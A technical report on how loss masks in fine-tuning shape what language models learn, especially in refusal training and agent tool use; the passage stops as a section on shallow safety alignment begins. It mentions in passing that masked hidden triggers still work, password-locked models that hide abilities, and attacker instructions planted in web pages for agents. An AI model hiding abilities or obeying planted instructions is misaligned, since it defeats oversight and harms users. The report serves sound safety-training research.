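# Loss Masking in Safety Training: How the Choice of Trained Tokens Shapes What a Model Learns

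## How a loss mask works and what masked text still teaches

A loss mask gives each token in a training text a weight that sets how much a language model's prediction of that token counts toward the training loss. Training adjusts the model to better predict tokens with weight 1, while the model reads tokens with weight 0 as context without being trained to predict them. Developers of chat models usually give weight 0 to the user's message and weight 1 to the assistant's reply. The choice matters for safety because training texts often contain things a model should understand but not write, such as a request for help with a weapon or a harmful answer that the rest of the example corrects.

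A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the model does this over a very large body of text. At each position, the training program computes a loss, a number that is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that actually follows. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

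A pretrained model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further next-token training on example conversations. Refusal training is SFT on harmful requests paired with replies that decline them. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge. A simple form raises the loss on a forget set, which is text containing that knowledge, and trains normally on a retain set to preserve the rest.

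Suppose an online pharmacy trains an assistant that can query a database of drug interactions. One training conversation reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, with special markers between its parts:

| Part | Content in this example | Who supplies it in use | Usual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | The pharmacy's standing instructions | The application | 0 |
| User turn | A question about combining two painkillers | The user | 0 |
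| Reasoning trace | The model's working, up to a decision to check the database | The model | 1 |
| Tool call | The database query | The model | 1 |
| Tool output | The record that comes back | The database | 0 |
| Reply | A warning about the dose, and a token that ends the turn | The model | 1 |

The weights follow from the third column, because training scores the text the model will have to write. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, applied this rule to the Tülu models by computing the loss only between the marker that opens an assistant turn and the next user marker. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, extends the rule to tools by scoring the calls and masking the results. He also advises scoring the end token so that the model learns when to stop. In a refusal example, the harmful request likewise gets weight 0 and the refusal gets weight 1.

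A mask can also exclude part of the assistant's own text. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) keeps wrong replies in the sequence at weight 0 and applies the loss only to the closing tag that labels them as wrong.

### The weighted loss

Call the tokens of the sequence x₁, x₂ and so on, and let wₜ be the weight of token xₜ. The weighted loss is

L = − [ Σₜ wₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ] / Σₜ wₜ

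A single token's loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token, so the loss is 0 when the model was certain of that token. The masked loss is a weighted average of these losses: the sum of each token's loss times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. When every weight is 0 or 1, most software marks the masked tokens with a special label, −100, and PyTorch's loss function leaves those tokens out of both the sum and the count. Fractional weights need an explicit weighted sum.

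By default, Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a widely used training tool, computes the loss only on the completion when each example consists of a prompt and a completion. But when the examples are whole conversations, the developer has to turn on a separate setting to restrict the loss to assistant messages.

Now let x stand for the whole prompt and y for the whole reply. The rule for multiplying probabilities gives

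log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

Full-sequence loss trains a model to predict both the prompt, log p(x), and the response given the prompt, log p(y | x). Completion-only loss trains only the second term. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents ordinary SFT as completion-only training, with the log p(x) term set to zero.

A model that trains on every token of its chats becomes "also a language model of the training text", as *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) puts it. The researchers in that study intended this, and they kept whichever version of the model predicted the full text best. In refusal training the effect is undesirable, because the training text includes harmful requests and full-sequence loss teaches the model to write more of them. Masking the prompt removes the direct pressure on log p(x),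 but completion-only training can still shift it as a side effect because the prompt and completion terms share the same parameters.

### Why a masked token still affects learning

Suppose a model is trained with completion-only loss on a prompt of four tokens, x₁ to x₄, and a reply of two, x₅ and x₆. The model processes the whole sequence. At each position, every layer computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context, and attention lets each position use the hidden states of earlier ones. The output at position 5 is the prediction of x₆, and it depends on what the model computed at positions 1 to 4. If the prediction is poor, backpropagation, the algorithm that computes how each parameter contributed to the loss, traces the error back through attention to those four positions and the parameters that produced their hidden states. The resulting update changes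 how the model represents such prompts so that the reply becomes more likely.

Let ℓₜ be the loss on token xₜ, and imagine that each position s uses its own copy θₛ of the parameters. The gradient of ℓₜ is then the sum of ∂ℓₜ/∂θₛ over every s from 1 to t − 1. Setting w₃ to 0 removes ℓ₃ from the total loss but keeps ∂ℓ₅/∂θ₃ and ∂ℓ₆/∂θ₃, which train the model to use x₃ as context. Only the last layer's final output at positions 1 to 3 receives no gradient, because no scored prediction depends on it. Gradients also pass through masked positions in designs that carry a running state from token to token. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), user, system and tool tokens have weight 0 but still update the state, and gradients from the assistant's tokens flow back through those updates.

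Position 4 is also trained directly. It holds the last prompt token, and its output predicts x₅, the first token of the reply, which has weight 1. A weight belongs to the token being predicted, and the model makes that prediction one position earlier. In chat formats, the last prompt position usually holds the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In refusal training, the model must use everything it has read in the request to predict the first word of a refusal from this position. Many libraries shift the labels by one position internally to account for the offset, and Raschka warns that a programmer who shifts them again can drop the first reply token from the loss.

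Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, tested what a loss mask prevents a model from learning and what the model still learns. They added one invented signature to 100 emails in a set from the company Enron, then fine-tuned GPT-2, a model with about 125 million parameters, on the set. When given the opening of the signature, the model trained without a mask completed it in 100% of samples, while the model trained with the signature masked completed it in none.

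In a second experiment, they inserted an odd three-word phrase into 100 emails and added a fixed watermark sentence to the end of each. When the phrase was masked, the model never produced it unprompted, compared with 6% of samples without the mask. But prompts containing the phrase still triggered the watermark sentence 89% of the time with the mask, compared with 75% without it. That difference could be noise, given one small model and 100 samples per test. The important result is that the model learned what the masked phrase was a cue for without learning to write it. Some developers want this effect when they let a model read risky text in pretraining without learning to produce it. It also means that masking a hidden trigger in the training data does not stop the trigger from working.

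Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, name two roles that a token has in training. It has a target role when the model is trained to predict it, and a context role when the model uses it to predict later tokens. A loss mask removes only the target role. To test how much this distinction matters, they replaced about a tenth of the tokens in a pretraining corpus with wrong but plausible words, which a language model chose to fit the preceding text. They measured the damage as the rise in loss on clean text.

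Masking the loss at exactly the corrupted positions increased the damage by 13% on GPT-2-large and left it about level on SmolLM2. Keeping every loss term and adding a flag to the input at the same positions, so that later predictions could take the errors into account, undid about 40% of the damage. Masking removes an error as a target but leaves it in the context, where plausible errors, unlike random ones, do more of their harm. The mask also discarded a tenth of the training signal, which may partly explain the poor result, and scattered errors in pretraining differ greatly from a well-formed prompt in SFT. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat a masked token as if it were absent.

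Masked text also changes what the model learns from the tokens that count toward the loss. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted invented customer records in SFT data at OpenAI. The input had weight 0, and the reply had weight 1 and ended with a four-digit code. The masked input also contained the code in one version, and a redaction notice in its place in another. They then hid the code and measured recall by exposure, which is log₂ of the number of possible codes minus log₂ of the true code's rank in the model's ordering. With 10,000 possible codes, exposure ranges from 0 to 13.29.

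For GPT-OSS-20B, 16 appearances of a record with the redacted input were enough to bring median exposure to the ceiling. With the code visible in the input, median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances. When the researchers put a different code into the input, the model trained on visible codes copied the new one every time. Both versions used the same scored tokens and mask, but the model learned to recall the code when it was redacted from the input and to copy it when it was visible. Encoding the code in a harder form, as a chain of fruit names, generally gave results in between.

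It seems reasonable to expect something similar in safety training, although the experiment did not test it. If a masked system message already tells the model to refuse, the model may mostly learn to follow the system message, and it may not refuse when that message is absent.

The evidence is less settled on whether a model can later reproduce text that it only read during training. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on documents with personal names in the inputs but not in the training targets. They then prompted the models with the text before a name and the name's first letter, and counted correct completions. On German hospital discharge summaries, the count rose from 40 to 57 after fine-tuning for Llama 3.2 3B but fell from 83 to 48 for Llama 3.1 8B. For a 1B model, it rose from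 25 to 91 in one run and to between 29 and 36 in four others. These figures bear on loss masks only if the training loss left out the inputs, and they vary too much to show a general effect in either direction. Still, they make it unwise to rely on the zero that Kosireddy and Lucas found for a single signature. Yuan and colleagues also cite later work by Kosireddy and Lucas in which the model's hidden states still encoded the identity of masked text.

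### Four operations that are easy to confuse

People say "masking" for several different things, and the differences decide what a model can learn.

| Operation | Can later tokens draw on the text? | Does training teach the model to write it? | What else the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking the loss | Yes | No | Nothing else |
| Blocking attention | No | Yes, unless the loss is masked too | Context for later tokens |
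| Token removal | No, only on a placeholder | No | Coherent context |
| Deleting the example | No | No | Everything the example would have taught |

Blocking attention keeps tokens in the sequence but stops other positions from attending to them. Developers commonly use it in packing, where they join several short examples into one long sequence to save time and do not want one conversation to serve as context for the next. Blocking does not by itself change which tokens count toward the loss. A blocked token is still a target, and the model still predicts the next token from its position.

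Token removal replaces unwanted tokens with a placeholder and masks the loss on it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares this method with loss masking as a way to keep chosen knowledge out of a pretrained model. Removal guarantees that the unwanted tokens never reach the model, but it leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences. Masking keeps the sentences whole, but the model can still learn from the unwanted tokens because they remain in its context.

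None of the token-level operations saves much computation. According to *Flatter Tokens are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* (2026), masked tokens still pass through the model, and standard frameworks still run backpropagation over the full sequence in every intermediate layer. Deleting the whole example avoids both computations. For tokens outside the loss, Hugging Face's trainer now skips the final conversion of hidden states into probabilities over the vocabulary, which lowers peak memory use.

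### How much the prompt counts

Developers can choose a setting between full-sequence loss and completion-only loss by multiplying the loss on every prompt token by a number called the prompt loss weight. Raschka's example is a record with 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 reply tokens. If the prompt loss weight is w, the prompt's share of the weighted average is 1,000w / (1,000w + 50).

| Prompt loss weight | Prompt's share of the loss terms | Share of each single reply token |
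|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1/1,050 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 1/100 |
| 0.01 | 17% | 1/60 |
| 0 | 0% | 1/50 |

With a weight of only 0.05, the prompt makes up half of the average here. Because the weights share one denominator, raising the prompt's weight also makes each reply token count for less, as the last column shows.

The effect of a prompt loss weight depends on the relative lengths of the prompts and completions in the data. In the datasets that Wang and colleagues measured, Flan V2, a collection of language tasks, averages about 356 prompt tokens to 31 completion tokens, while Open Assistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, averages about 35 to 213. With full-sequence loss, prompt tokens would account for about 92% of the loss terms in Flan V2 and 14% in Open Assistant. With a prompt loss weight of 0.05, their share of the total weight would be about 36% in Flan V2 and less than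 1% in Open Assistant. A weight that worked on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to another, and experiments are needed to find out whether a given share helps or harms.

The percentages count loss terms and don't measure influence on the model. The model soon learns to predict a system message that opens every example. The message's tokens then have a loss near zero and change the parameters very little, but they still count in the denominator when the loss is averaged. This makes the reported loss lower than the loss on the replies alone, so the losses of two runs with different masks are not comparable.

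### Averaging per token and per example

The losses in a training batch can be averaged per token or per example. Averaging per token applies the weighted formula to the whole batch, so each example counts in proportion to its scored tokens. Averaging per example computes each example's mean loss, then takes the mean of those.

Suppose a batch trained with completion-only loss contains a 25-token refusal and a 475-token helpful answer. Averaging the loss over all tokens gives the refusal 5% of the weight and the answer 95%. Averaging within each example first, then across examples, gives each half the weight, so each refusal token counts 19 times as much as each answer token. Refusals tend to be short, so a developer who averages over all tokens may be giving them far less influence than their number in the dataset suggests.

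The mask's effect depends on whether the loss is averaged per token or per example. Suppose the developer narrows the mask until only five tokens of the refusal count. With per-token averaging, the refusal's influence on the batch falls to about 1%. With per-example averaging, it stays at one half but is concentrated on those five tokens, so a wrong label on any of them can have a large effect on the model.

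Developers have settled the matter in different ways. The makers of Nvidia's open model, as *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes, ran SFT in two stages, averaging over all output tokens first and per conversation afterwards, to reduce the dominance of long outputs. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), whose authors found that averaging per example encourages brevity, uses a compromise in which each token's weight is the inverse square root of the number of scored tokens in its example. In the batch above, the refusal would then get about 19%. (LLaDA is a diffusion model, and there "masked" tokens are the ones that the model has to fill in, so the word has the opposite sense.)

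In reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own text, the averaging order can also change how long its answers become. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two runs that differed only in the line of code that sets this order. Answers became concise in one run and rambling in the other. In SFT, the replies are fixed in advance, so the order mainly affects which examples the model learns most from.

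The choice of denominator also matters within a single example. If the loss covers a fifth of the tokens, dividing by the number of scored tokens instead of all tokens makes the effective update about five times as large. With 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 reply tokens, and only the reply scored, the factor is 21. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) controls for this confound by running both versions. If the denominator changes between two masks, a developer comparing them may be measuring the effect of a different step size rather than of the masks themselves.

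## Whether to train on prompts, system messages and tool outputs

The usual mask excludes user prompts, system messages and tool outputs from the loss, but a developer can train on any of them. Several experiments on ordinary instruction data found that training on prompts made a model more useful, mostly when the prompts were long and the replies short. None of them used refusal training, where the prompts are harmful requests, so they are weak evidence of how training on prompts would work with safety data.

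*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard reasons for masking prompts: loss on the prompt wastes gradient signal, and the model may memorise prompts instead of learning to respond to them. OpenAI's fine-tuning service once offered a compromise between masking prompts and training on them fully, a prompt loss weight set to 0.01 by default. Its documentation said that a small weight could stabilise training when completions were short. OpenAI withdrew the setting in January 2024. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) found no published test of this advice, so they tested it in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*.

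### Experiments that scored the prompt

Huerta-Enochian and Ko fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2, on three versions of Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. They trained each model on each version at ten prompt loss weights from 0 to 1, for a total of 60 runs. Completions were about three times as long as the prompts in one version and about eight times as long in another. The third version reversed the examples, so the model had to predict the instruction from the answer, and the completions were only 8% as long as the prompts.

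On the two datasets with long completions, they found no significant relation between the weight and performance on 13 benchmarks. On the dataset with short completions, they fitted a curve that rises and then falls:

score = 0.781 − 4.284 (w^0.301 − 0.652)²

Here w is the prompt loss weight, and the score is the average of the benchmarks, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The exponent spreads out the small weights, where most of the tested values lie. The curve peaks at w^0.301 = 0.652, or w ≈ 0.24. Prompts in this dataset average about 179 tokens and completions about 15, so prompts still make up roughly three quarters of the loss at that weight.

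The best weight depended heavily on the benchmark. Scores on four tests with multiple-choice or short answers were highest at weights between 0.01 and 0.1, but they varied by less than two percentage points across weights. Scores on two tests of long answers, graded by another model, varied by about twenty points and were highest near a weight of 1. Complete masking almost always gave the worst result on these six tests and on a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Six translation tests showed no clear pattern. Each setting had only one run, so differences of a point or two could be chance, but the twenty-point differences are less likely to be.

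*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared completion-only loss with loss on both the instruction and the reply, leaving out only the fixed markers of the chat template. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on seven datasets of 1,030 to 13,533 examples. Including the instructions in the loss raised the mean score on 18 standard language tasks by 0.5 to 2.5 points for all seven datasets. For six of them, it also raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 1.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The largest relative gain in win rate was from 4.4% to 9.8%. Both figures are far below the 79% that Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 scored on the same test.

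The gains were larger when instructions were long relative to the replies. Shi and colleagues also took samples of different sizes from Tülu V2, a large dataset, keeping instructions about ten times as long as replies. The model gained more when they used fewer examples. This pattern may not hold for small datasets with a different ratio of instruction to reply length. With LIMA, a curated set of 1,030 examples, the gain was 0.8 points on the standard tasks and zero on AlpacaEval.

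Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave the prompt and the reply separate loss weights. They fine-tuned five base models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on three datasets, testing 35 combinations of weights from 0 to 1. Completion-only loss did not have the best average score over five benchmarks for any of the 15 pairs of model and dataset, and full-sequence loss had it for one. The best combination for each pair beat completion-only loss by an average of 6.55% in relative terms. Nine of the 15 gains were under 5%, and the other six were over 10%.

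That average overstates what a developer should expect, because the researchers picked the best of 35 settings using the same benchmark scores they reported. A fairer figure comes from a follow-up experiment in which they trained every model further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. After DPO, the advantage over completion-only loss was 2.44% when they chose the weights by the scores before DPO, and 8.01% when they chose them by the scores after it.

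The method of averaging makes the results harder to interpret. Chatterjee and colleagues divide the loss by the number of tokens with a non-zero weight, while the formula in the previous section divides by the sum of the weights. Weights of 0.4 and 0.4 therefore give the same balance between prompt and reply as 1 and 1, but make the loss 0.4 times as large. Under plain gradient descent, this means smaller steps, though Adam, the usual training algorithm, cancels most of the effect. Across 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, a reply weight of 1 was best in only 18, while a prompt weight of 0 was best in 32. If all six prompt weights did equally well, 0 would be best in about 12. Some of the reported gain may come from the size of the updates rather than from training on prompts.

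Their results on length also disagree with those of the two earlier studies. They found a rank correlation of 0.5 between prompt weight and completion length. This evidence is too weak to overturn the earlier finding, because it comes from only three datasets. With three points and no ties, a rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.

Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller comparison in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 synthetic maths problems, once with the prompts masked and once without. Across five African languages, the model that also trained on prompts averaged 31.8%, while the masked model averaged 29.7%. They suggest that the extra text helped the model with the languages. That is plausible, since the base model knew little Yoruba or Zulu, but the masked model did better in Igbo and Hausa,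 and each language had only 250 test questions. Ogundepo and colleagues also summed the loss over tokens instead of averaging it, so including the prompts made the total loss larger.

### Whether reduced overfitting explains the gains

Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced overfitting. A model can memorize replies when they are short or few, and training on the instructions as well gives it more varied text to fit.

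"Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions" measured the loss on replies alone for models trained on LIMA. The model that also learned the instructions had a higher loss on the training data (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower loss on new data (1.17 against 1.32), a sign of less overfitting. The paper also tested how closely each model's answers to its own training prompts matched the originals, using BLEU, a measure of word overlap. Training on the instructions as well lowered the overlap on all seven datasets, by 0.9 to 7.0 points.

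If reduced memorisation caused the gains, datasets with larger falls in overlap should also show larger gains. This was not the case on the standard language tasks, where the three datasets with the largest falls (3.2 to 7.0 points) gained less than one point each, while three others with falls of 1.2 to 2.0 points gained more than two. The results fit better on AlpacaEval, where the dataset with the largest fall had the second-largest gain and LIMA, with the smallest fall, had none. However, the dataset with the largest AlpacaEval gain had one of the smallest falls. These results give the overfitting explanation only partial support, and seven datasets are too few to be conclusive.

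Huerta-Enochian and Ko ran a similar test on 10,000 training prompts. Models trained at weights from 0 to about 0.1 reproduced most of the training completions (BLEU scores near 80), and the overlap fell only at higher weights. Models did best on the multiple-choice and short-answer tests at weights between 0.01 and 0.1, where memorisation had barely changed, so less memorisation cannot explain those gains. It may explain the larger gains on long answers.

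For the small weights, they propose another cause. Models trained at those weights ended up with parameters closer to their pretrained values, which may have preserved more of what the models learned in pretraining. They also tested OpenAI's explanation that a small weight stabilises training, but found that training loss fluctuated more at small non-zero weights than at 0.

Other ways to limit overfitting did not clearly replace the prompt loss. Huerta-Enochian and Ko tried four, including weight decay and dropout. A fractional prompt weight beat all four on the rescaled average, but the methods were nearly level on the plain average. Shi and colleagues tried penalising the model for moving away from the base model's predictions. This kept scores on the standard tasks close to the base model's, but when training on LIMA, it cut the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a harder version of the test,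 from 2.6% to 0.1%.

Refusal data is often easy to overfit, because refusals are short and tend to use the same phrases. Training on the prompts as well could reduce overfitting, but it would also teach the model to write harmful requests. Using more varied refusals, or mixing in ordinary requests with helpful answers, should make memorisation harder without this side effect.

### What the studies measured about safety

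These studies mainly measured helpfulness, knowledge and reasoning. The table lists the measures closest to safety.

| Study | Closest measure to safety | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huerta-Enochian and Ko | TruthfulQA | Best weight between 0.01 and 0.1 for written answers, near 1 for multiple choice |
| Shi and colleagues | Average of TruthfulQA, a toxicity test and an ethics test | Higher on four datasets and lower on three when training scored the instructions |
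| Chatterjee and colleagues | Sensitivity to misspelled, reworded or reformatted prompts | Completion-only loss was the least sensitive setting in 1 of 15 cases |
| Ogundepo and colleagues | None | None |

The changes in the second row range from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 8.3. They average a gain of 0.6, but without the 8.3-point gain the average is a loss of 0.6. That large gain also seems to reflect an unusually low baseline score, because adding random noise to the model's inputs during training, with the instructions still masked, raised the score on the same dataset by 9.3 points.

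Robustness in the third row means that a model responds consistently when a user makes a typo or rephrases a prompt. Chatterjee and colleagues found that lower reply weights made models less sensitive to such changes. They did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. A model that handles typos well could still comply with a jailbreak. None of the four studies measured refusal rates or attack success rates.

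Shi and colleagues warn that training on toxic instructions may produce undesirable outputs, and that instructions must be free of harmful content if the loss includes them. Refusal training cannot meet that condition because its prompts include harmful requests.

### Why alignment researchers usually mask prompts

Alignment researchers often train a model to show one specific behaviour and then study how it generalises. Some who run or supervise such experiments say that leaving prompts unmasked is one of the most common mistakes in the field and can change the results a great deal. Their reports are based on experience and don't include controlled comparisons.

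The basic objection to training on prompts is that the model learns to produce user messages as well as replies. In one account from 2021, a customer-service model made a sexual remark while its developer was demonstrating it to a potential customer. The developer later found that a user had written the remark in the training data. In another account, a tool for reading information from a model's internal states showed that a model made oddly confident predictions about the user's message before it began. A researcher traced this to training on the whole conversation.

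When many examples open with the same long system message, full-sequence loss encourages the model to memorize it word for word. Kosireddy and Lucas's experiment with a repeated email signature supports this. Practitioners suspect that the repetition also degrades the model more generally.

Practitioners also cite limited capacity as a reason to mask prompts in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. If those parameters have to encode prompts, they may have less capacity for the behaviour under study. One researcher found that masking made it easier to train password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, without damaging their other abilities. The capacity argument seems stronger for varied user messages than for a fixed system message, which the model soon learns to predict.

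Another researcher countered that models often improve when they train on side tasks related to their main one, which is the idea behind pretraining. Chatterjee and colleagues' results support this argument. When they trained models only on the prompts of Tülu V2, with a weight of 0 on the replies, the models improved over their base versions on four of the five benchmarks, all except AlpacaEval. With the two smaller datasets, most of the improvement was on a test of following precise instructions.

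The two positions are compatible, because a side task such as predicting the requests can make a product more capable and still spoil an experiment. A researcher studying what a model learns from 500 insecure code samples needs to know that the effect came from the code rather than from predicting the requests. The researcher who raised the issue was mainly concerned with research, and expected odd effects to be less common in ordinary commercial training.

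Completion-only loss also changes the probability a model assigns to prompts, even though prompts are not targets. Chatterjee and colleagues compared three base models with their fine-tuned versions on the Tülu V2 training data, and all three assigned the prompts a lower probability after completion-only training. The researchers suggest that this may harm the model's understanding of instructions. Being less likely to write user messages may make a model safer, but an average over ordinary prompts is weak evidence about harmful ones.

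Masking the user's turn can still leave some of the user's words in the loss, because replies and reasoning traces often repeat part of the request, and those repeated tokens have weight 1. A refusal that restates the harmful request in full therefore trains the model to copy it. It is an open question whether this also teaches a model to write such requests unprompted.

### Tool outputs and retrieved text

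An agent's training data mixes the model's own text with outside text, such as search results, web pages and program output. The case for masking the outside text is strongest in reinforcement learning, where masking follows from the mathematics.

Suppose an agent takes actions a₁, a₂ and so on, and the environment returns observations o₁, o₂ and so on. Let hₜ be everything in the context before action aₜ. The probability of the whole sequence τ is

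p(τ) = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · P(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

where π is the model and P is the environment. Training changes the parameters θ of the model, and P does not depend on them. In the gradient of log p(τ), the environment's terms therefore disappear:

∇ log p(τ) = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

The learning algorithm multiplies this gradient by a measure of how well the attempt went. If a program leaves the observations unmasked, it treats a page of search results as text the model generated. Training then makes the model more likely to generate that page after a successful attempt and less likely after a failed one, even if the page was accurate both times.

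*ZeroSearch* (2025) trains models to use a search engine by simulating one. LLaMA-3.2-3B averaged 36.07 on seven question-answering benchmarks when retrieved documents were masked during training, compared with 34.53 when they weren't. The masked version scored higher on five benchmarks and the same on two. Without the mask, the reward during training also dropped substantially. The comparison covers only one small model, but the result agrees with the derivation.

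Whether to mask text should depend on who wrote it, even when the text contains retrieved facts. *R-Search* (2025) masks the documents a search returns but scores the evidence passages the model writes from them, so that the model learns to select and use what it finds.

The derivation does not apply to SFT, where predicting an observation is ordinary next-token training, so the reasons for masking observations there are practical. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve maths problems with code, masks the interpreter's output so that the model does not memorise results the interpreter will supply anyway. Verma (2026) warns in the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that a web agent that learns to predict tool outputs may invent a page's contents instead of calling the tool to read it.

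Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested the SFT convention directly in *Don't Mask the Environment*. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 50,000 recorded sessions of an agent working at a command line. Terminal output made up about 45% of the tokens. One version of each model trained only on the agent's reasoning and commands, and the other also trained on the terminal output. Both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, which trained only on the agent's text. Each model was tested with 16 attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

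| Model and stage | Measure | Output masked in SFT | Output scored in SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B after SFT | Success on one attempt | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| 4B after reinforcement learning | Success on one attempt | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| 4B after reinforcement learning | At least one success in 16 | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| 8B after SFT | Success on one attempt | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| 8B after reinforcement learning | Success on one attempt | 12.3% | 11.0% |
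| 8B after reinforcement learning | At least one success in 16 | 23.6% | 27.0% |

Scoring the output helped the smaller model after reinforcement learning. For the larger model, it raised the chance of at least one success in many attempts but lowered the single-attempt success rate. On a separate set of 225 code-editing tasks, scoring the output raised single-attempt success after reinforcement learning from 9.7% to 13.9% for the 4B model and from 12.7% to 14.2% for the 8B model. The stated margins of error cover variation between attempts but not between training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

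Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the gradients for commands and for terminal output. At the start of SFT, the two pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. Within 20 steps the similarity had fallen to about zero, so learning to write commands no longer helped the model predict their results. The model trained with terminal output masked became worse at predicting that output than the base model. The model trained with terminal output included in the loss kept that ability, and after reinforcement learning it also varied its commands more, which may be why it solved more tasks over repeated attempts.

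The experiment does not contradict *ZeroSearch*. Zhang and colleagues trained the model to predict tool output during SFT, while the *ZeroSearch* comparison included retrieved text in the reinforcement learning loss. Zhang and colleagues' results also weaken Verma's warning somewhat, since agents that often invented terminal output should have done much worse on these tasks. But they did not count invented outputs or test unsafe actions. For an agent that gets one attempt at a task it cannot undo, the 8B model's lower single-attempt success rate matters more than its gain over 16 attempts.

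Training on tool output also carries a risk that these experiments did not cover. A web page or email can contain instructions that an attacker has planted for the agent. If a developer includes such text in safety training to teach the agent to ignore the instructions, computing the loss on that text would also train the model to write such instructions.

### What recent open models document

Recent published recipes, such as those for Nemotron 3 Super and *AgentMath*, mostly keep to text that the model writes.

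*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an exception in iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model that learns to fill in hidden tokens. During SFT, iLLaDA's developers hid random tokens anywhere in the conversation, whereas earlier diffusion models were trained with only parts of the reply hidden. iLLaDA therefore trained on prompts as well. Its developers trained it for 12 epochs on about 25 billion tokens of instruction data, using the same procedure as in pretraining. That dataset is much larger than the small ones on which Shi and colleagues saw the largest gains.

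A published model may also come without the information needed to rebuild its mask. According to Verma, the chat template for Qwen3.5 lacks the markers that Hugging Face's trainer uses to find the assistant's text. Qwen's developers declined requests to add them, saying that masking is the training software's job. A developer who turns on assistant-only loss with the original template gets either an error or a mask that excludes every token from the loss, depending on the version. Checking the mask would reveal the second problem.

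### Choosing what to score

The decision to train on a piece of text should depend more on whether the model should ever write such text than on its length. The loss weight can vary within a dataset, so a developer can train on the prompts in ordinary examples and mask them in examples with harmful requests. The weights below are starting points for developers to compare on their own data.

| Training data | Weight to start with | Basis |
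|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests or planted instructions, of any length | 0 | Follows from what the loss trains; no direct experiment |
| Harmless prompts much longer than the replies | Compare 0 with 0.01 to 0.25 | Huerta-Enochian and Ko; Shi and colleagues |
| The same, with fewer than about 10,000 examples | Compare 0 with 1 as well | Shi and colleagues |
| Replies longer than the prompts | 0 | No significant effect in Huerta-Enochian and Ko's main experiment |
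| One system message repeated across examples, or training with a small adapter | 0 | Practitioners' reports |
| Tool output in SFT | 0; also try 1 if reinforcement learning follows | Zhang and colleagues |
| Tool output in the reward-weighted loss of reinforcement learning | 0 | The derivation above; *ZeroSearch* |

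## Which parts of a refusal to train on

Refusals usually make up a small part of a fine-tuning dataset. Suppose a developer trains on a batch of 1,000 examples, each with an 80-token prompt. Fifty of them pair a harmful request with a 20-token refusal, and the other 950 pair an ordinary request with a 500-token helpful reply.

With completion-only loss, averaged per token, refusals make up 1,000 of the 476,000 scored tokens, or about 0.2%. Full-sequence loss raises the refusal examples' share to 5,000 of 556,000 tokens, or about 0.9%. But 4,000 of those 5,000 are prompt tokens, which train the model to write harmful requests.

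| Loss | Averaging | Share on refusals | Share on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion-only | Per token | 0.21% | 0% |
| Full-sequence | Per token | 0.18% | 0.72% |
| Completion-only | Per example | 5% | 0% |
| Full-sequence | Per example | 1% | 4% |

A developer who wants refusals to count for more can average the loss per example, repeat the refusals or give them a higher weight. All three work better than adding the prompts to the loss, but they don't change which tokens within a refusal the model learns most from.

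### Why refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call safety training shallow if it changes a base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of the reply. They compared the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the chat versions that their developers had trained to refuse. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, the Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

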